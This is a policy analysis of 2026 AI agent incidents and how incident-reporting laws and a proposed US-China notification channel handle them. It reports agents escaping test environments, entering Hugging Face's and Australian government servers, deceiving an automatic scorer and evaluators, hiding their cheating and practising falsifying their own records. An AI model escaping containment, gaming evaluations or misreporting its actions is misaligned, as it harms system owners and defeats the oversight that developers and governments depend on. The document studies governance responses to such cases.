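The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting incidents. The next day three agencies, including the National Security Agency, published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. These practices are voluntary, and the task force's demands carry no penalty unless a law provides one.

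The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can compel companies to answer its questions. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the FTC demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as part of an investigation it had begun that summer. The FTC is relying on its long-standing power to police unfair and deceptive practices. An AI's escape doesn't in itself deceive consumers, so the FTC's lawyers will probably have to compare what the companies promised about their safeguards with what they did.

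Congress was still arguing over drafts. A 2025 Senate bill defined loss of control broadly enough to include an agent that merely disobeys its instructions. A draft that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have let officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Almost every incident of the summer would count as loss of control under the Senate bill, but it is doubtful that any of them would have let the government stop a model under Anthropic's draft.

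### Would the law have required a report?

California and the European Union both had reporting rules before July, so the incidents test how these rules work in practice. METR (2025) had already drawn on both sets of rules to work out what a company's safety framework should contain.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. One kind is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", though the act doesn't define loss of control. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes that include a model evading its developer's control. The financial threshold is close to the $1.4 billion that Apollo Research uses to separate a deviation from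 bounded loss of control.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so neither provision applies. A third provision, which is more likely to apply, covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. A lawyer could argue either way, and the main question would be whether deceiving a scorer is much evidence of catastrophic risk.

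The European rules have a lower threshold. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to decide first whether it could still "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", the code's test for loss of control.

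Europe's AI Act covers cyberattacks, but it may not apply to the summer's best-known incident because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's prototype was never going to be released, and only about 5 percent of the agents ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol. California's act applies to models that a company uses internally, but it counts mainly extreme harm, so it may not cover the incident either.

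Neither deadline would have sped up disclosure much. OpenAI and Anthropic both went public within about a week of realising what their agents had done. The long delays, of up to three months, came before anyone at either company understood what the agents were doing. A duty to monitor tests and keep searchable records would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

*EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that Europe's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first requests for information under the AI Act about the agents' breaches in October. The requests are an early step and imply no finding against either company. In July, *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) had described a European "governance gap" on autonomous cyber operations, and the companies' answers may show how wide it is.

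### Conduct, disclosure or access

China's documents mostly address the agent's conduct. TC260 describes how agents misbehave, then gives guidance to the people who develop, deploy, operate and use them. This suits agents whose makers and operators are different companies, like those on Tencent's cloud, but with so many people involved, it can be unclear who is responsible. American law has a similar problem. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

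California and the EU focus on what developers disclose. This approach doesn't require officials to predict every kind of misbehaviour, but it depends on companies to notice it and classify it honestly. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what, when and how to report. Washington's first instrument, access to the model, gives officials their own information, but it is also the easiest of the three to use for other purposes, such as keeping a model away from foreign rivals.

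These choices only partly resemble the news framing. American rules are mostly about companies, although many American headlines were about an agent that went rogue. Chinese outlets celebrated a Chinese model's rescue of Hugging Face, but TC260 left the rescue out of its boxes. The closest resemblance is in China, where specialists and the documents both recommend monitoring and limited permissions, but both come from the same small professional world.

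### Did the coverage move policy?

An incident can change a rule without media coverage, because officials can read a company's statement themselves. The effect of the incidents on rules is easier to show than the effect of the news stories.

| Date | Step | Link with an incident | Likely without the summer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | California's SB 53; EU code | None | Yes; both came earlier |
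| May 2026 | Chinese guidelines on agents | None with the summer's | Yes; they came earlier |
| June | US order on early access | None with the summer's | Yes; it came earlier |
| Summer to October | FTC investigation | Asks about safety incidents | Doubtful |
| 14 September | Framework 3.0 | Describes the incidents without names | Yes, but with different examples |
| 21 September | UN scientific panel's brief | Names OpenAI | Doubtful |
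| October | White House demand for disclosure | Follows Anthropic's visa forms | Probably not then |
| October | AI Office's requests | Concern OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents | No |
| November | Chinese pact and rules for devices | None stated | Probably |

The table suggests that the incidents mainly led officials to use or illustrate rules they already had. Under TC260's annual schedule, a third framework was due in September regardless of what happened in July. The UN brief is the clearest example of a policy text that names an incident, though it isn't a rule. According to a Chinese news article by 张 (Zhang), the UN's independent scientific panel on AI used its first brief to review how OpenAI's agents broke isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating.

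The visa forms are the best evidence that officials reacted quickly to an incident, but they don't do much to show that the media influenced them. Anthropic told the government about the forms, so officials would have known without any press coverage. The incident also involved a government website, which may explain why the federal government demanded disclosure faster over 20 useless forms than over an attack on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Still, the White House was responding after months of stories about escaped agents, and that coverage may have made officials readier to act on a small case.

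Attention to the big laboratories may also have made the rules narrower. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to new regulation in New York State, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that alarm over these laboratories has overshadowed a more worrying event. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that freely available models running on ordinary devices could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. A reporting duty that covers only the largest developers would miss a worm like this, because none of them would be running it.

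This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the news. A university demonstration has no victim and no chief executive for a committee to question, and either difference could explain why officials reacted less to it. Similarly, ROME reached English-language news in March and the Chinese guidelines on agents came out in May, but no public evidence connects the two.

In China, officials may well have influenced the media rather than the reverse. CCTV's reports on Framework 3.0 discussed agents, polluted training data and hidden weaknesses in software components, but didn't tell viewers that one of the framework's boxes described that summer's most famous AI story. A June draft of the framework would reveal more about the incident's influence than comparing more headlines. If that draft lacked the sentence about real outside systems, the sentence was almost certainly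 added because of the incident. Showing that media coverage also mattered would require knowing whether the drafters had been reading OpenAI's statement or the newspapers.

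## What the differences mean for international coordination

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they haven't said publicly what counts as one. An official drafting a warning will face many of the choices journalists faced in July, but will have less time, and the other government will closely examine the wording for signs of guilt.

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) traces the idea of government talks on AI to a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met once, in Geneva the following May, but the planned second round didn't take place after Donald Trump returned to office. Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later that they had agreed to a dialogue between governments,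 according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Fudan paper, citing The Wall Street Journal, names three risks under consideration for the agenda: advanced models that fail or get out of control, autonomous weapons that do the same, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open models. DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

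US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the idea more specific on 20 September, when he met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) didn't mention a mechanism in its headline or summary, which described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on trade.

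Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and both governments announced a channel for AI incidents. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, and Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, called China's one-page statement "light on details". The statement also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, separate from the AI channel.

### What the channel is for

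The best-known difference between the two announcements is that the White House referred to "super intelligence" (SI) and the Chinese government to AI. In the texts that ChinaTechNews reproduces, the White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The difference in dates is trivial, but American officials have also described the channel's purpose in several ways.

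| Date (2026) | Speaker | What a warning would be about |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent | AI incidents that could affect national security |
| 25 September | White House | "SI incidents" |
| 26 September | Chinese government | "AI incidents" |
| 3 October | Bessent | Something going wrong with AI |
| 10 November | Bessent | A serious incident involving the sender's own models |

These descriptions would lead to different reports. An agent that wiped a hospital's records would cause a serious incident, but it might not affect national security. The November version has a larger gap, because a government has no incident of its own to report when an agent of unknown origin attacks its companies, as happened to Hugging Face for days in July. To help in such a case, a channel would have to let governments ask each other whether an agent is theirs, as well as admit to incidents of their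 own.

The October description comes from Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. A week after the White House announced the agreement, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. The presidents probably agreed on the principle and left the procedure for later.

It is still unclear how much of the procedure exists. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that the governments were setting up a direct channel for warnings and would compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public on who would staff the channel, what would trigger an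 alert or what the recipient should do. The governments also hadn't announced a date for the November round of talks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but it doesn't provide the agreement's text, and a financial news site is weak evidence for such an important agreement. It also says the two men discussed superintelligence without defining it. It isn't clear whether their conversation counted as the November round.

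The channel came out of trade talks. China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University explains that trade negotiators were a convenient choice to handle AI because they already met often. They may be less suited to running an alert system, because whoever receives a warning about an escaped agent needs to be able to read a server log, or reach someone who can, at any hour.

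### From an escape to a warning

The channel might have to handle an incident like the one OpenAI disclosed in Australia, but involving a Chinese service. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026 during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

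The first difficulty would be detection. If the case followed the same timetable as the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would realise what had happened nine days after the intrusion began. The Chinese government might know much earlier, because it requires network operators to report incidents within four hours. Its investigators could spend a week tracing an intrusion from the United States before anyone in Washington had anything to tell them. Both governments might also be unaware of the intrusion, since the organisations Anthropic contacted about Claude's intrusions hadn't noticed them. Better monitoring would help with this far more than better vocabulary would.

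Once OpenAI had told the American government, an official would have to classify the event. It wouldn't be an SI incident if SI meant superintelligence in the sense AI researchers use. An official who knew that the White House uses SI for AI in general would probably include it, but might still ask whether reading health statistics was serious enough. A Chinese official would naturally classify it as a 安全事件 (ānquán shìjiàn), which can mean a safety incident or a security incident, and could file the report without having decided whether it was about an accident or an attack. That would be convenient at first, but it could leave two ministries with different ideas of what had happened.

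The company would probably supply the first description, and companies tend to choose mild words, such as Tencent's "unintended" browsing. A government that copied such a phrase into a warning would tell the recipient something about the cause but very little about the danger. "Loss of control" is too broad, because it covers everything from a deleted database to human extinction. The government could instead leave out the label and state which systems the agent entered, when, what it copied or changed, and whether it was still running.

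Then somebody would have to translate the message. An American official might write this:

> During a security exercise, one of our agents escaped its test environment and entered a server in Hangzhou.

Without context, an English speaker could take the sentence to be about a spy. A translator has to choose 智能体 (zhìnéngtǐ, an AI agent) over 特工 (tègōng, a secret agent) and 代理 (dàilǐ, a proxy or representative). "Exercise" could become 演习 (yǎnxí), which suggests a military or emergency drill, when the writer meant something closer to 练习 (liànxí, practice). "Our" makes a private company's software sound like the government's. An experienced translator who knew the background would get all this right, but the channel's translator might be working at night from a two-line message without that background. It would be safer to write that an AI system built by a private company had left a software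 test and entered the server without permission.

Coverage of Bessent's November speech shows how easily reporting can drop conditions. EconoTimes paraphrased him in English as saying that either government could alert the other to a serious incident involving its SI (super intelligence) models. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that either side could warn the other about 人工智能相关的严重事件, "serious incidents related to AI". This version omits both "super intelligence", which Sputnik had translated literally in September, and the limit to the sender's own models. A Chinese reader would therefore expect the channel to cover more incidents than Bessent described. That broader coverage would be more useful, but only if both governments knew they had agreed to it.

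### An accident that looks like an attack

The most dangerous mistake would be for one state to take an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Fudan University warns that governments find it increasingly hard to distinguish between a technical malfunction, an accidental escalation and a deliberate attack when an AI system is involved. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche makes a similar argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He thinks the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could misread a technical event as an attack.

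The Hugging Face break-in shows why this is plausible. An investigator would normally take the agents' skill and speed as signs of a well-resourced attacker, and Hugging Face at first described an adversary. It had little chance of working out the agents' motive from their actions, because the evidence that they were trying to pass a test was in their transcripts, which only OpenAI had.

Political distrust would make it harder to believe that an incident was an accident. China's state security minister had named American models as a threat to critical infrastructure, and its commerce ministry had treated a blog post by Anthropic's chief executive as American policy. Officials who think this way could easily dismiss a report of a failed company test as a cover story. American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese company because of the party's power over it. Such suspicion would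 be reasonable, since a government that had carried out an attack would have good reason to blame a runaway agent.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a warning could achieve. Suppose that the victim's government starts by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that an intrusion was an accident and an 80 percent chance that it was an attack. It then updates this estimate with Bayes' rule:

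new chance of accident = (0.2 × A) ÷ (0.2 × A + 0.8 × D)

A is the chance of receiving a given message if the intrusion was accidental, and D is the chance of receiving it if the intrusion was deliberate.

| What the victim's government receives | A | D | New chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that it was an accident | 0.95 | 0.30 | 44% |
| The same statement, with logs that survive checking | 0.90 | 0.05 | 82% |
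| Nothing, if it assumes that developers notice escapes at once | 0.05 | 0.70 | 2% |
| Nothing, if it knows that developers often take a week or more | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% |

The statement alone helps, but an attack remains the more likely explanation. The logs help much more because they are harder to fake. But they are also what the sender would least like to share, because they could reveal unpatched flaws, a model's abilities and how a company trains it. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. That could include the internet addresses an agent used and the times of its connections, which the victim could compare with its own records.

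The two rows about silence suggest that the channel could even do harm. If officials expect a prompt warning after every accident, they may treat silence as evidence of an attack. In 2026, developers were often silent because they hadn't noticed anything. Officials on both sides would need to know how slowly companies detected their own escapes that year. An immediate reply of "we don't know yet" would also be useful.

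Investigators can also blame the wrong party in less dramatic ways. OpenAI's agents consulted Chinese models during their attack, so an investigator who found those queries first might have suspected a Chinese operator. China's security ministry confused the attacker with the victim in its August article about the break-in, and an intelligence agency could make the same mistake in a crisis.

### Three cases, three definitions

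The governments will eventually need a threshold for what counts as an incident. A narrow definition would cover only harm that crosses from one country to the other, while a broad one would cover any unauthorised act by an AI agent. Both work badly for the best-known cases of 2026.

| Case | Narrow: harm across the border | Broad: any unauthorised autonomous act | Intermediate: entry into another party's system, with the other country affected or not yet ruled out |
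|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes, at first |
| Kimi K3's escape to GitHub | No | Probably | No |
| Agents on Tencent's cloud | No | Yes | No, on what is known |

Under the narrow definition, the United States wouldn't have reported the Hugging Face break-in, because an American company's agents had attacked another American company. Kimi K3 did cross a border in a sense, as a Chinese model in an American company's test, but it only downloaded public files. The agents on Tencent's cloud were bothering a Chinese map service. A channel that used this definition would have carried none of the three incidents, so nobody would have had practice using it when a serious case came.

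The broad definition would cover all three and much else. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 698 incidents on X in six months, or nearly four a day. Officials who received warnings at that rate would soon stop reading them carefully.

The broad definition also leaves open which country should report an incident. Under Bessent's November description, China would report Kimi K3's escape because the model was Chinese, even though an American company ran the test. Tencent's agents were evaluating other developers' models, so different countries might be responsible for the cloud and the model. A rule requiring the operator's government to report would be easier to apply, since the operator can stop the agent and usually has the records.

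Under the intermediate definition, an operator must report when an agent has entered a system without its owner's permission and the operator can't yet rule out that the other country is affected. OpenAI would have had to report on 20 July, because it was still finding accounts on other services a week later. Once it knew where its agents had been, it could have sent a second message to close the matter. Kimi K3 wouldn't qualify because it didn't enter anyone's private system. The zoo researchers at Tencent wouldn't qualify either, unless their many attempts had got them past Amap's defences into something private.

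There is a precedent for reporting incidents before the facts are clear. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Including unexplained incidents was useful because neither government had to establish the cause before calling. AI incidents are far more common and usually much less serious, so the same rule would need a higher threshold of harm or access. But it would remove the temptation to wait until a company had decided how to describe the incident.

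### Will anyone answer?

The best-known reason for doubt dates from February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Thorbecke recalls that the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line, and Beijing declined the call. Washington said the balloon was a surveillance device, while Beijing described it as a civilian airship that had blown off course. China's defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

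China understood what the call was about, so a better glossary wouldn't have helped. But the framing of the event probably did matter, because a minister who took the call might have seemed to accept the American account of a spying operation that the military had to answer for. An AI incident could put officials in the same position if the public had already settled on a version of it. If a hashtag about an American company losing control of its model was trending, a Chinese official might find it awkward to accept a private explanation. An American official would have similar trouble if the headlines were about a rogue Chinese AI.

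The sender also has reasons to keep quiet, because reporting an escape gives its rival an argument to use against it. In the Axios interview that Brown reports, Bessent used an incident this way when he said that a case in which Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had made the Chinese realise how powerful their technology was. That information was already public, but if officials used private warnings in the same way, countries would soon send fewer of them. The two governments would therefore need to promise not to publicise warnings without consent.

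Thorbecke also objects that a hotline works only after something has gone wrong. According to Fudan's survey of American opinion, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, is more sceptical and regards technology talks with China as mostly process with little substance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees some value in safety talks but wants tighter export controls alongside them. After the May summit, by contrast, Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

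*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, draws a different lesson from the Washington summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement. It argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis. Regular contact would deal with several of the problems above. Officials could send each other invented incidents and compare how they had classified and translated them. The confusion over "exercise" would then come up in a drill rather than in an emergency. During the cold war, operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline sent test messages every hour, often passages of literature, so they at least knew that the line worked and that someone was at the other end.

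Practice wouldn't have forced Beijing to answer in 2023, and a leader can always order a subordinate not to pick up. But practice could make silence more noticeable. If officials had exchanged messages every week for a year, both sides would recognize a refusal to reply as a deliberate signal.

### Companies, scientists and the United Nations

Thorbecke would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly, because regulators may struggle to keep up with the technology. The Hugging Face case supports this. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the escape with the break-in by talking to each other, without diplomats. Engineers also have the logs and share more vocabulary with one another than their governments do. In September OpenAI called for "secure channels of communication" among governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer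 from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

A direct exchange between American and Chinese laboratories would be harder. They compete for the same customers, and Anthropic has campaigned to keep advanced chips out of China. Export controls may also get in the way. China's commerce and science ministries have proposed them for 23 AI technologies, partly because they fear the technology could escape control or spread improperly, EconoTimes reports. The ministries say normal international exchanges can continue, but an engineer might want legal advice before sending a foreign competitor details of how an agent escaped. A neutral body that received reports and removed the commercial secrets could help.

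Scientists from both countries have already agreed on many research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of a meeting in Singapore in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Their priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, and a way to identify agents so that people can trace what they do. They also treat behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of loss of control. This gives officials a category between an ordinary fault and a catastrophe, a category the incident channel lacks.

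Traceable identity would help most with attribution. If every agent carried a credential that its operator couldn't easily deny, Hugging Face might have found out in minutes whose agents they were. The credential would have to be built into the network or the cloud service, because OpenAI's agents practised falsifying their own records and an escaped agent might discard a label it could remove. A spy agency wouldn't label its agents, but an unlabelled intruder would look more suspicious. That suspicion would be useful, though unfair to someone running a downloaded model on an ordinary computer.

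The Singapore document is, in its own words, "not a policy document", and its contributors took part as individuals, so an Alibaba employee's help in writing a list of research priorities doesn't commit the company to reporting anything. But the document could save the governments time, because negotiators could start from terms that specialists on both sides have already accepted. A companion report on agents compares the rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union under ten principles, including the ability to interrupt an agent and to audit what it did.

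The United Nations can reach countries that talks between Washington and Beijing leave out. Australia has no seat in those talks, although it was one of the places that an escaped model entered. On 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, so the developer and the victim of the July break-in spoke in the same forum. The UN's scientific panel had reviewed the incident two days earlier. An account from such a panel could become a common reference for governments that distrust each other's newspapers. The Security Council would be a poor place to send an urgent warning, because the United States or China could veto any response that needed the Council's approval.

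China is also building its own institutions. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and gained 28 partner countries at its Shanghai conference in 2026. These networks could spread warnings to governments with few AI specialists. They could also spread Chinese definitions, and the English edition of Framework 3.0 would make that easier. If the United States and its allies used other definitions, a country in both networks might have to report the same escape in two ways. The Fudan researchers sensibly suggest using bilateral channels for crises and multilateral bodies for broader rules. Even then, countries using a bilateral channel would need a way to tell a third country that an agent was in its hospital system.

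### Are interests the real obstacle?

A sceptic could say that most of these differences matter little, because the two governments compete for military and economic power and would go on competing even if every official spoke both languages perfectly. In June, Bessent called China's getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Bessent, who is responsible for the American side of the channel, thus seems more worried about losing to China than about an accident. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes him as saying in November that "our interests will not always coincide", and notes that he made no commitment to slow development.

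There is good evidence that China and the United States can reach agreements on AI without a common vocabulary for it. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although their governments had no common vocabulary for AI safety. The statement didn't require either side to give up anything it was known to want. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a channel, even though their governments' statements used different names for the technology. On chips, the two governments understand each other very well and still disagree. The United States tightened its restrictions again shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thinks farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or semiconductors.

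Vague wording can even help coordination. If negotiators had insisted in September on defining an AI incident, they might have discovered that Beijing wanted to include American export controls or that Washington wanted to single out open Chinese models. The two governments also used different names for the same dialogue, which let each president present the agreement at home in the terms he preferred.

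The sceptics are probably right to doubt any agreement to limit AI development. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI where it was and that this was "China's position also", as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. He was broadly right about China's position, since Beijing had just rejected Amodei's slowdown. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Better translation wouldn't change those priorities.

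The argument is weaker when applied to warnings. Neither country gains by mistaking the other's accident for an attack, so their interests here are fairly close. Both also have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with powerful open models. A warning about that threat would be easier to send because the sender wouldn't be admitting its own fault, although Beijing might object if Washington used each warning to criticise Chinese models. China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, said at the event where Bessent spoke that cooperation might not resolve every challenge but that "none can be resolved without it".

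When interests do overlap, whether a message works depends on practical details, and wording is only one of them. The record of 2026 suggests that slow detection would cause the longest delay, since detection took days or months, while a confused translator might add an hour. Reluctance to share logs would prolong suspicion more than a badly chosen verb would. But wording is much easier to fix than either of those problems, and an hour could matter if an agent were still inside a power company's network.

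The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could name a duty office in each capital, publish a reporting threshold and agree on a short bilingual form without giving up any advantage in the AI race. If they still haven't done so after several more meetings, lack of interest is more likely to be the reason than misunderstanding.
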